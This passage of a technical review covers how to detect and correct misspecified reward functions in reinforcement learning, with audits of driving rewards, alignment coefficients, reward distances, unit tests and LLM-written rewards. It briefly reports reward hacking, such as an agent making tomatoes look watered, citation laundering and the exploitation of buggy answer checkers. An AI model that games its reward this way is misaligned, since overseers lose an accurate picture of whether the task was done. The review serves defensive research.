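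Training an agent and watching it can also be misleading, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. A good reward may look bad because the algorithm failed to learn, and a bad one may look good because the situations it gets wrong did not come up. Suppose users prefer state A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A, as users want, so the error does not show. If a change in the service later makes A unreachable, the agent goes to C, although users would prefer B.

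### Eight sanity checks

Knox and colleagues drew up eight checks for their study of self-driving cars. The table applies them to SWIM. Some of the examples are hypothetical, such as the bonus for falling latency.

| Check | Question | Example in SWIM |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Does the reward contain hints about how to behave? | Part of the penalty for changes discourages switching |
| 2. Wrong order | Does a trajectory score higher than one that everybody prefers? | Recommendations stay on while 40 per cent of requests go unanswered |
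| 3. Wrong risk tolerance | How large a risk is worth taking under this reward? | Removing a server before a possible surge in traffic |
| 4. Learnable loophole | Does bad behaviour that a trained agent repeats earn more reward? | Switching recommendations on and off to collect a latency bonus |
| 5. Missing attribute | Does the reward leave out an outcome that matters? | Failed requests |
| 6. Redundant attribute | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | All three channels include the penalty for changes |
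| 7. Trial-and-error design | Did someone adjust the reward until an agent behaved well? | Feit and colleagues found the weights by experiment |
| 8. Incomplete description | Did the developer write down the reward, discount factor, time step and end of the task? | Treatment of failed requests in the average latency |

A reward function that fails any of checks 1 to 4 has a fault. Failing one of the other checks is only a warning, since a missing outcome may not matter. Only check 4 needs a trained agent, because it starts from observed behaviour.

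Real goals can conflict with each other, which may make the check on shaping seem too strict. For example, a penalty for using fuel could discourage a car from accelerating out of danger. Knox and colleagues answer that if the weights are right, trading fuel against safety improves the drive as a whole. But a penalty for changing lanes could keep a car close to an unpredictable pedestrian with no benefit in return, because changing lanes isn't bad in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a simple example in which mixing even a little reward for the means into the reward for the end leads to very poor results.

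### The audit of self-driving rewards

Knox and colleagues posted their audit in 2021 and published the journal version in 2023. It covers the 19 papers mentioned earlier, of which 13 clearly used shaping and two more arguably did. For ten papers, the auditors worked out the reward in detail, usually by writing to the researchers, because only one paper fully described its learning problem.

The auditors could run a simple test of check 2 on nine of these ten rewards, published between 2017 and 2020. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed a higher return. In an example from Knox's slides, a car gets 1 for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 for crashing, so its return is 3, while a parked car gets 0. One of the published rewards gives up to 1 per step for speed and subtracts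 10 for a collision, so eleven steps at top speed more than make up for a crash.

The auditors calculated returns without discounting, although most of the papers used discounting in training. Discounting would not usually help a reward pass, because the crash comes at the end of the drive and its penalty would count for even less. One of the seven rewards that failed came from a racing video game, where crashing harms nobody. Without it, six of the eight rewards for ordinary driving failed.

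Despite these results, the trained cars did not necessarily crash on purpose, because a car that can reach its destination usually earns more reward by doing so, whatever the order of the two worse outcomes. Knox and colleagues also suspect that trial and error had removed the most obvious loopholes, since all eight research groups that described their design process had used it. The wrong order matters when the car can't easily arrive. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car stuck behind an obstacle. If the car loses reward at every step, it will eventually lose more by waiting than by driving into the obstacle.

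Later reviews found that weak rewards were still common. Abouelazm and colleagues criticise fixed collision penalties, which are the same for a slow bump and a high-speed collision with a pedestrian. They also list nine papers whose rewards ignored comfort, and note that a car rewarded for speed or distance can earn reward while driving away from its destination. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the driving simulator CARLA, still reports poorly shaped rewards and goals merged into a single number that hides the trade-offs. Abouelazm and colleagues did not calculate returns as the 2021 audit did, so it is unclear from their review whether the share of rewards that favour a crash has changed.

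### How much risk a reward accepts

Two of the nine rewards ranked the parked car above the crash, but that says little about how safely a car would have to drive. Check 3 measures this with a gamble. The car can stay parked, or it can set out and arrive with probability $p$ or crash with probability $1-p$. At the indifference point, both choices have the same expected return:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

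In the earlier driving example, the return is 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The equation becomes $0 = 10p - 50(1-p)$, so $p = 5/6$. Under this reward, driving has a higher expected return than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six.

To find the penalty for a stricter standard, solve the equation for the return of a crash. If the owner will accept only one crash in 100,000 trips, $p = 0.99999$ and

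$$G(\text{crash}) = -\frac{p}{1-p}\,G(\text{success}) = -99{,}999 \times 10 = -999{,}990$$

Few people would guess this number. Someone who thought −50 was too lenient might try −500 and consider it cautious, but one crash in 51 trips would still be acceptable under that reward.

A penalty this large creates practical problems. Knox warns that clipping, which limits every reward to a fixed range, can undo it. If the range is −1 to 1, success earns 1 and a crash earns −1, so a car that crashes on every second trip breaks even. A car that loses almost a million points per crash early in training may also learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that can already drive, or with a small collision penalty that rises to its true value as the car improves. A service that learns from live traffic can't safely start with a small penalty, because its early crashes are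 real.

To compare the published rewards with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted each indifference point into a distance. If a successful trip is $L$ kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, the distance per collision is

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) L$$

With $p = 5/6$ and trips of 10 kilometres, that is 55 kilometres per collision. None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17, and even the strictest would allow a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a driver. The auditors estimated the drunk teenagers' collision risk roughly, by multiplying that of sober teenagers by 37, but the gap is large enough to leave plenty of room for error.

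The same calculation works for SWIM. Suppose removing a server adds 0.3 to the reward per step for ten steps and the change itself subtracts 0.3, so the agent gains 2.7 if traffic stays low. If traffic surges, latency rises from 0.5 to 5 seconds, which lowers the weighted satisfaction term by 2.84 per step, or 28.4 in total. Ignoring discounting, removing a server raises the expected reward as long as the probability of an overload is below 2.7/28.4, or about one in ten. The site's owner can probably say whether an overload in one of every ten removals is too many, even if they have no opinion about a weight of 4 on satisfaction.

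### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

A single pair of trajectories can reveal a fault, but it does not show whether one imperfect reward is better than another. Muslimani and colleagues designed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose. A person compares pairs of trajectories, and a program compares the same pairs by their returns. The coefficient measures how well the two agree:

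$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only for the person. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

The driving example has four options, which form six pairs: arriving safely, staying parked, crashing, and a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. With a return of −50 for a crash, the reward function ranks five pairs as most people would but puts the gamble above staying parked. The coefficient is therefore $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

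A tie lowers the coefficient less than a reversal does. The 2017 utility function for SWIM gave all overloaded configurations the same value. Suppose an engineer ranks a fast site first, an overloaded site with ten servers second and an overloaded site with five servers last. The function orders two of the three pairs as the engineer does and ties the third, so the coefficient is $2/\sqrt{3 \times 2} \approx 0.82$. If it had ranked the five-server site above the ten-server one, the coefficient would have been 0.33.

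The score depends heavily on which trajectories the person compares. If a crash had a return of −100, the gamble would be worth −1 and all six pairs would agree, so the coefficient would be a perfect 1. But the indifference test shows that a crash on one trip in 11 is acceptable under this reward.

Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same mix of starting states. If one trajectory starts in a quiet period and the other in a busy one, shaping can change their returns by different amounts and reverse their order. Developers who take examples from a service log should therefore pair trajectories with the same starting conditions. The coefficient also depends on the discount factor, so it can expose a discount factor that is too low even when every reward is right.

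Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 people with reinforcement learning experience, using the Hungry Thirsty task. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and repeatedly chose the better of two reward functions. They saw either the reward functions alone, the reward functions with the coefficient, or the reward functions with the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on that reward function spent more time not hungry.

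| Information shown | Correct choices | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| With the coefficient and a plot | 95% | 1.83 |

The researchers report a 41 per cent relative increase in success, and the table shows a rise of 28 to 30 percentage points. For 82 per cent of participants, the most useful information was in the conditions with the coefficient, though three people chose perfectly without the coefficient.

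The test favoured the coefficient because the "expert" ranking came from the number of steps without hunger, the same measure that decided which reward was better. Participants with the coefficient therefore had a summary of nearly the right answer. A real expert would make mistakes, and the study did not count the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

A second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used a more realistic task. Eleven practitioners set all eight weights of the Lunar Lander reward, aiming to match the judgements of a person who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. All of them could see the return of each trajectory in every pair, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on these six people's rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. Workload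 was 30 per cent lower with the coefficient, but participants still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it.

The groups were tiny and the results within them varied widely. The difference in landings was significant in a one-sided test ($p = 0.042$) but would not have been in a two-sided one. The researchers assumed the eight features were enough to describe the task, so the study doesn't show whether the coefficient helps people notice that a term is missing.

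How many comparisons a developer needs depends on the task. In Hungry Thirsty, 12 trajectories (66 pairs) gave much the same scores as 1,200. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used the coefficient to filter candidate rewards for a racing game. There, the coefficient predicted which agents people would prefer only after the researchers had collected enough comparisons. Their own design runs collected at most four rounds of ten, which was probably too few.

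If nobody has recorded any trajectories, people can compare imagined ones. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, describe each imagined trajectory only by its totals, such as the number of critically ill people and the severity of a lockdown. Their program shows people only pairs that differ in at most two totals and that the remaining candidate weights rank differently. A SWIM developer could ask the owner to choose between a site that responds in one second without recommendations and one that responds in two seconds with them.

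Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also used the coefficient to check rewards that a language model wrote from a description of the task. Even an extremely detailed description of the intended reward often produced no better agreement than no description. Developers who let a language model write the reward code therefore need these checks as much as those who write it themselves.

### Distances between reward functions

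A different kind of measure compares two reward functions with each other. The best known is the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced. It first removes any potential-based shaping. Let $m(x)$ be the average reward for leaving state $x$, taken over random actions and random next states, and let $\bar{m}$ be the average of $m(x)$ over random states. The adjusted reward is then

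$$R_{\text{adj}}(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\left(m(s') - \bar{m}\right)$$

If a developer adds shaping that raises the potential of state $s$, the reward for leaving $s$ falls. The average reward for leaving $s$ falls by the same amount, and since the formula subtracts this average, the two changes cancel. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions and turns it into a distance:

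$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are equivalent, 0.5 if their correlation is 0.5, and 1 if they are opposite. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant does not change the distance.

To find out whether a reward is right, a developer would need a correct one to compare it with, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing several independently produced rewards, since a result that several methods agree on is more likely to be correct. In SWIM, this would not help if every developer forgot to include failed requests in the reward. The coefficient does not require a correct reward, because a person can judge which trajectory is better without being able to write a formula for it.

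EPIC is still useful when a trusted version exists. If a developer rewrites SWIM's reward code without meaning to change its behaviour, the distance between the old and new versions should be zero. Interpreting any other value is harder. Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent optimised for reward $B$ loses at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

when judged by reward $A$, where $K$ is larger if the chosen transitions poorly represent what the agents will do. A steady reward of size $\lVert R_A \rVert_2$ adds up to $\lVert R_A \rVert_2/(1-\gamma)$ over time. Even with $K = 1$, a distance of 0.1 therefore guarantees only that the loss is no more than 1.6 times that sum. *STARC* (2023) adds that a developer usually wants to know the loss as a share of the reward that was available, and proves that EPIC gives no such guarantee.

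### Unit tests

Since a reward function is code, developers can also test it as code. A unit test runs a piece of a program on a fixed input and checks the answer. For a reward, the input can be one step or a short trajectory that someone has made up. Five tests for SWIM might look like this:

| Expected result | Fault that would break it |
|---|---|
| A latency of 20 milliseconds gives a satisfaction of exactly 0.5 | Code that passes milliseconds instead of seconds |
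| One more server, with all else equal, lowers the reward | Missing minus sign in the cost term |
| A step with no answered requests scores below one with all requests answered | Code that records a missing latency as zero |
| 100 requests answered in 1 second without recommendations beat 60 answered in 5 seconds with them | Revenue from unanswered requests |
| Switching recommendations off and on again earns less than leaving them alone | Bonus for falling latency |

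The test for milliseconds checks an exact value because comparing a fast site with a slow one would miss the fault. The fault would change satisfaction from 0.5 to −1.45. The test with 100 requests uses the overloaded site from the earlier example, and the published revenue formula fails it.

Developers can produce many such tests by making a recorded trajectory worse in one way and checking that its score falls. *HERALD* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a hand-written reward for language models that search for information and cite their sources. The reward combined seven terms, including answer quality, the cost of searches and a general penalty for cheating. One edit deleted all the searches. Another replaced a citation with one that did not exist. A third, which the paper calls citation laundering, replaced a citation with one to a real passage that the model had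 never retrieved.

The reward rejected the deleted searches and invented citations on all 593 questions tested. With no failures in $n$ independent tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or 0.5 per cent here, at 95 per cent confidence. Citation laundering succeeded more often. When Liu and colleagues tried up to eight replacement passages per question, the best one scored at least as well as the honest citation in 6.7 per cent of cases. The reward's existing penalty for laundering, about 0.08, was too small, and increasing it by 1.2 stopped every attack in the test.

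A larger set of penalties worked less well, and 3.4 per cent of the attacks still succeeded. One of the extra penalties applied to citations that the benchmark did not list as supporting evidence. Some of the original answers had this penalty, and swapping the citation removed it. In one case, the edit would have lowered the score by 0.39 under the simpler repair, but removing a penalty of 0.8 turned this into a gain of 0.41. Adding a penalty to SWIM could have the same effect if bad behaviour sometimes avoids it, so developers should rerun all the tests after each addition.

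Liu and colleagues then trained one model on the original reward and another on the repaired one. The repair did not reduce citation laundering in normal use, mainly because laundering was rare. The penalty applied in only 18 of 58,368 training trajectories. A test can therefore find a real fault that has little effect on what an agent learns, though a more capable agent might still discover the fault later.

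Fuzzing, a technique from software security, feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs and can expose faults that people didn't think to test for. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing programs that check a language model's answers and award the reward. It found that realistic bugs in these programs let wrong answers through in mathematics, coding and tool use, and that search methods could exploit the bugs. For SWIM, a fuzzer could generate random latencies, traffic and server counts, including zeros and missing values. It would report any result that should be impossible, such as a positive cost term or a satisfaction above 0.5.

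Some tests need hardly any human judgement. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) checks whether trajectories that achieved the goal score higher than those that failed. This works when success is obvious, as in landing a spacecraft, but not for a website, whose task never ends. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) uses pass-or-fail tests to define the task itself, with the best trajectories passing them all, so the developer has to get the tests right instead of the reward.

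### Testing the tests

A reward function may pass its tests because it is correct or because the tests are weak. Mutation testing distinguishes these cases by planting faults in the function's code. Each faulty version is called a mutant, and the tests "kill" it if at least one of them fails. The share of mutants killed is the mutation score.

Thomas and colleagues turned their catalogue of real faults into 15 ways of planting them. Three concern the reward: changing the discount factor, rescaling the rewards and giving rewards less often. Of these three, their tool includes only the first, because the other two depend too much on how each reward is written. An older tool, described in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023), can add random noise to the rewards.

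Both tools train agents on the faulty versions. To measure how good a set of test situations is, Thomas and colleagues train ten normal agents and ten agents for each planted fault, then check whether the situations reveal a difference in how often the normal and faulty agents succeed. This method is too slow for a quick check of a reward formula, and it needs a measure of success outside the reward.

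Mutation testing takes much less computation if a developer runs the unit tests directly on altered versions of the reward code, because no agent has to be trained. For SWIM, a developer could create these versions, called mutants, by removing the minus sign from the cost term, changing the unit of latency, deleting a term or swapping two weights. If the five tests detect seven of ten mutants, the mutation score is 0.7, and the three undetected mutants show where tests are missing.

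Some mutants should survive the tests. Doubling every reward, for example, is harmless, and only a test of an exact value would detect it. Swapping the weights of revenue and cost, however, hides an error without correcting it. The test with 100 requests, which the original reward failed, now passes because recommendations add only 0.5 to the reward, which no longer makes up for the 0.8 lost to slower pages. But the reward still counts revenue from requests that the site never answered. A developer who adjusted weights until every test passed could hide an error in the same way.

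The catalogue by Thomas and colleagues also suggests tests that apply to many rewards. One fault it lists is a shaping potential that is not zero at the end of a task. A program can detect this by generating random trajectories from the same starting state and checking whether the discounted shaping rewards on each add up to the same total. Another is a reward that doesn't cover everything the agent might do. A fuzzer can often find these gaps.

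### Faults that pass every test

In the highway merge experiments by Pan and colleagues, agents with large networks earned more reward by stopping on the ramp. A developer could have compared smooth merges with rough ones and safe drives with crashes and still missed this problem, because none of those examples includes a car that never joins the road. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including very different kinds of behaviour. They produced their own examples by partly training agents on various rewards, which is possible in a simulator but not in a service that has no safe place to experiment. Human demonstrations are an alternative, though people seldom demonstrate behaviour they haven't thought of.

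A reward function is harder to check when the people it affects disagree. Knox and colleagues compare only trajectories that nearly everyone would rank the same way, which leaves out the trade-offs people argue about. Suppose a site's owner and a representative of its visitors rank four trajectories and disagree on two of the six pairs. A reward function without ties must contradict one of them on each of those two pairs, so its coefficients for the two people can average at most 0.67. The coefficient can show how far a reward function favours one side, but someone still has to decide whose ranking counts. Muslimani and colleagues used one expert's ranking and left groups of experts to future work.

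Tests with made-up numbers also can't reveal that the live measurements are wrong. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* lists a planned fault in which a data centre's temperature sensor reads 5 °C too high. If the reward used the same sensor, the agent would learn to waste energy on cooling, even though the formula would pass every unit test. In SWIM, a test may supply a latency that includes failed requests while the monitoring software leaves them out. To catch this, a developer has to test the measurements and the formula together, for example by sending the site 100 requests, making 40 fail, and checking what reaches the reward function. A sensor can drift after the agent starts learning, so the developer has to repeat such tests while the service runs.

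## Correcting a misspecified reward

The obvious way to correct a reward that ranks behaviour wrongly is to change a weight in its formula and let the agent learn again. This is quick, but the new weight applies in every situation the agent meets, including those it already handled well.

### Editing a weight or a term

On the overloaded SWIM site described earlier, the agent leaves recommendations on because they add 1.0 to weighted revenue and subtract only 0.8 from weighted satisfaction. If a developer raises the weight on satisfaction from 4 to 6, the loss becomes 1.2 and the agent switches recommendations off.

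Now suppose the site has the same traffic but enough servers to answer every request. Recommendations raise its response time from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, but the owner wants them on because they raise revenue by half. The satisfaction term falls by 0.204. With a weight of 4, this lowers the reward by 0.82 and the agent keeps recommendations on, but with a weight of 6 it lowers the reward by 1.22 and the agent switches them off here too. No weight on satisfaction gets both cases right, because the overloaded site needs a weight above 5 and the fast site needs one below 4.9. Counting revenue only from answered requests gets both right, because it lowers the reward for recommendations on the overloaded site and changes nothing on the fast one.

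*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes tuning a robot's reward as a cycle in which a change corrects the behaviour in one environment and breaks it in another. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports that even small changes to a reward can cause large changes in how well the policy performs. A developer should therefore repeat the pre-training checks after every edit. Many rounds of trial and error can also overfit a reward to one algorithm.

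### Treating the written reward as evidence

Editing a reward function fixes only the errors that someone has found. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes a way for an agent to allow for errors that nobody has noticed. The agent treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, taking into account which situations the designer had in mind when writing it.

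In one example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so her reward favours short routes that stay off the grass. The robot later comes across lava, which her reward doesn't penalise. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight in. Alice never thought of lava, so she would have written the same reward whether or not she minded it. The missing penalty is therefore no evidence that lava is safe.

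To put this into mathematics, let $\phi(\tau)$ list the features of a trajectory $\tau$, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. The reward for the trajectory is $w^\top\phi(\tau)$, where $w$ contains one weight for each feature. Alice writes the weights $\tilde w$ for an environment $\tilde M$, while the weights $w^*$ would express what she wants. The model assumes that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she would like in that environment:

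$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\tau) \mid \tau \sim \pi(\tau \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right]\right)$$

The number $\beta$ describes how good Alice is at writing rewards. Suppose she chooses between two rewards, one leading to behaviour worth 1 to her and the other to behaviour worth 0. With $\beta = 2$ she picks the better one 88 per cent of the time, and with $\beta = 0$ she picks at random.

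Bayes' rule reverses the calculation and gives the probability of each possible intention $w$:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature count when the robot follows Alice's reward in $\tilde M$, and $P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before she wrote anything. $\tilde Z(w)$ is the sum of the numerator's exponential over all the rewards she could have written.

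There is no lava in $\tilde M$, so the lava count is zero whichever reward Alice writes. The weight on lava therefore affects neither the numerator nor $\tilde Z(w)$. If the robot's initial beliefs about the weights are independent, it learns about grass from her reward but not about lava.

The robot then has to act sensibly on this uncertainty. Maximising the expected reward would not help. If the robot thinks the weight on lava could equally well be −10, 0 or 10, the average is 0 and it drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of possible weights $w_i$ and choose the trajectory that does best when each step is judged by the least favourable of them:

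$$\tau^* = \arg\max_\tau \sum_{s_t \in \tau} \min_i\, w_i^\top \phi(s_t)$$

Lava now counts as −10 and the robot goes round it.

This rule depends on what counts as zero. Adding a constant to every feature doesn't change which trajectory has the highest expected reward, but it can change which one has the highest worst-case reward. If all of one action's features are zero, the robot picks it over another action unless the other is better under every sampled weight. The researchers tried three reference points and got the best results by comparing each option with the average behaviour in the training environment. They expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

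The tests used grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of each test map was lava. In a second version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training but disagreed about lava, which one of them read as a target. A robot that followed the written reward literally often went to lava squares, while a cautious robot using the method preferred a target that both sensors recognised. The method also reduced contact with lava when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements per square. It worked less well when the reward relied on a program that classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because that program could mistake lava for a target.

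SWIM's revenue error resembles the case with two sensors. On a normal day, a reward based on arriving requests and one based on answered requests would produce the same behaviour, so an agent that knew the developer had only normal days in mind would consider both versions possible. On the overloaded site, switching recommendations on earns 0.2 per step if arriving requests count and −1.0 if only answered ones do, while leaving them off earns 0.0 either way. The cautious choice is to leave them off, which is what the owner wants. This works only if someone thought to measure answered requests and include them in the list of features.

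Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the cautious robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. A robot can usually drive round a strange square, but a website can't avoid a surge in traffic, and during the surge every available action may be unfamiliar. Their model also assumes that the written reward works reasonably well in the environment the designer had in mind. P25's reward in the Hungry Thirsty task did not work well even there, so the method would treat endless drinking as evidence of what P25 wanted.

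### Writing a separate reward for each environment

Ratner and colleagues used the same model to make rewards easier to write in the first place. The designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, without worrying whether it works in the others. A program treats these rewards as independent pieces of evidence and combines them:

$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \propto \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, \tilde M_i)\right)P(\theta)$$

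$\tilde\theta_i$ is the reward written for environment $\tilde M_i$, and $\theta$ is a possible reward shared by all the environments. In new environments, the robot maximises its expected reward under the resulting distribution over $\theta$.

Two studies compared writing a separate reward for each environment with the usual method of writing one reward for all of them. In the first, 30 people recruited online adjusted sliders to set the reward weights for five grid maps. In the second, 60 people did the same for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Each participant used both methods. Averaged over the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4 per cent less time, and participants rated it 84.6 per cent higher for ease of use. The resulting rewards also led to 69.8 per cent less regret in new environments. Regret is how far the robot's behaviour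 falls short of the best possible behaviour, judged by the true reward.

Part of this improvement could have come from the statistical model instead of the separate rewards. To check, the researchers applied the same kind of inference to the rewards participants had written for all environments together. This lowered regret, but separate rewards still did significantly better in both studies.

Three further experiments on grid maps, each with 80 new participants, examined when separate rewards help. Over this wider range of problems, the average savings fell to 25.7 per cent for time and 43.6 per cent for regret. Separate rewards helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. Both methods were easy with only two types per map, and both required the designer to consider every trade-off at once with all five. Separate rewards saved a significant amount of time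 with five maps but not with three, seven or nine, although they still led to less regret.

Participants could see the path they were supposed to produce, so they only had to find weights that led to it. A real developer must also decide what the system should do. For SWIM, the developer could write separate rewards for a quiet night, a busy afternoon and an overload, using the simulator to see what each would lead to. If the fast site then needed a satisfaction weight below 4.9 and the overloaded one a weight above 5, the conflict would suggest that the error was in a term and not in the weights. The program would not detect the conflict, because it combines whatever rewards it receives.

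### Turning complaints into a penalty

People often recognise bad behaviour more easily than they can write a formula against it. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, use this in a method called ITERS, which repeats the following steps:

1. Train the agent for 10,000 or 20,000 steps, then show the user the ten trajectories with the highest return.
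2. Let the user mark a stretch of bad behaviour and give a reason by naming a feature of the state, naming the actions or writing a short rule.
3. Generate 10,000 similar trajectories by keeping whatever the reason mentions and randomising everything else.
4. Train a neural network on them to predict how many times the user has objected to behaviour of this kind.
5. Subtract a penalty based on this prediction from the written reward, and continue training.

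If $n_t$ is the number of objections that the network predicts for the most recent steps, the agent receives

$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\, n_t$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows if the user keeps objecting. Gajcin and colleagues call this reward shaping, but it is meant to change which policy is best, whereas potential-based shaping leaves the best policy as it was.

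They tested ITERS on three tasks, each with a term missing from the reward.

| Task | Missing from the reward | Behaviour marked | Average number of marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal on a 5 × 5 grid | Penalty for turning | Four turns in a row | 3 |
| Driving on a highway | Penalty for changing lanes | More than two lane changes in five steps | 123.33 |
| Managing a shop's stock | Cost of deliveries | More than five orders in a week | 4.34 |

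Under the original reward in the grid task, the agent received 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for every step forward, but lost nothing for turning. From three squares away, walking to the goal had a return of 1 − 3 = −2, while turning on the spot had a return of 0, so the agent turned forever.

With the best value of $\lambda$, ITERS matched an agent trained on the correct reward in all three tasks. For driving, the researchers judged this by the number of lane changes. Driving needed far more marks because an agent can change lanes too often in many different traffic situations. Small values of $\lambda$ did not correct the behaviour within the 30 or 50 rounds allowed. On the grid, $\lambda = 0.2$ worked more slowly than $\lambda = 0.1$, possibly because strong penalties also discouraged good actions.

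In the ITERS experiments, a program supplied all the feedback, marking trajectories by a fixed rule without mistakes. Real users would overlook some bad behaviour and change their minds about some of it. In the shop task, the user's reason was a rule that counts the orders in a week, and a developer with such a precise rule could add it to the reward. ITERS would be more useful to someone who can point to a problem but can't edit the code. ITERS also shows the user complete episodes, which a website doesn't have. Gajcin and colleagues suggest showing the most interesting moments instead, using Sequeira and Gervasio's method.

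*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a related method that uses comparisons instead of marks. A person repeatedly compares a trajectory from the current agent with one from a reference policy, such as an earlier version of the system. A neural network learns a correction that the program adds to the written reward. Training keeps the correction small where the written reward ranks the two trajectories as the person does. Where the rankings differ, the correction tends to lower the reward for the worse trajectory instead of raising it for the better one, because most harmful errors set the reward too high.

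Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, who developed the method, tested it on the traffic, COVID and glucose tasks and on a small gardening game. In the game, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can instead stand on a square that makes them all look watered. In all four tasks, the method did at least as well as every alternative, including methods that learn a whole reward from comparisons. It also worked when the reference policy was random. The comparisons again came from a program. In the glucose task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse.

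### Letting a language model revise the code

A language model can revise a reward function by rewriting its code, as a person would. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a robot task and the simulator's source code, excluding the reward. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, and Eureka trained an agent on each. It kept the function whose agent scored highest on a separate measure of success, then sent GPT-4 a summary of how the value of each part of that reward had changed during training. GPT-4 used the summary to write the next 16 functions.

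After five rounds, Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks. When the model received only the success score, without the summary, performance on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 per cent on average. To correct an existing reward, a developer can use it in place of the model's first attempt. On the tasks where Ma and colleagues tried this, the resulting reward was better than both the human reward and the one Eureka wrote from scratch. They suspect that designers usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a reward.

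*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the language model to judge the agent's behaviour directly, based on a description or a few examples of the desired behaviour. This suits goals that are hard to put into a formula, such as negotiating in a versatile way. Unlike Eureka, though, it produces no reward code for a developer to inspect or test.

Many variations on Eureka have appeared since 2023. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), published in October, introduces a benchmark called BIRD that puts 14 methods into a common framework. The researchers ran six of them on 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards. They also tested 30 design choices separately on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

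- giving the model the last four turns of its conversation
- giving it feedback in summarised form
- using success at the task as the score
- judging each agent at the point in training when it earned the most from its own reward

Further rounds brought smaller and smaller gains. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards were weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. Adjusting weights could not have repaired the overloaded SWIM site without breaking the fast one. The rewards also did not move towards the ones supplied with the simulators. The researchers measured the EPIC distance between the two sets of rewards for four methods on ten robot arm tasks. Between the first and last round, the distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations and rose in ten. However, a different reward can produce equally good behaviour, and the supplied rewards had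 faults of their own.

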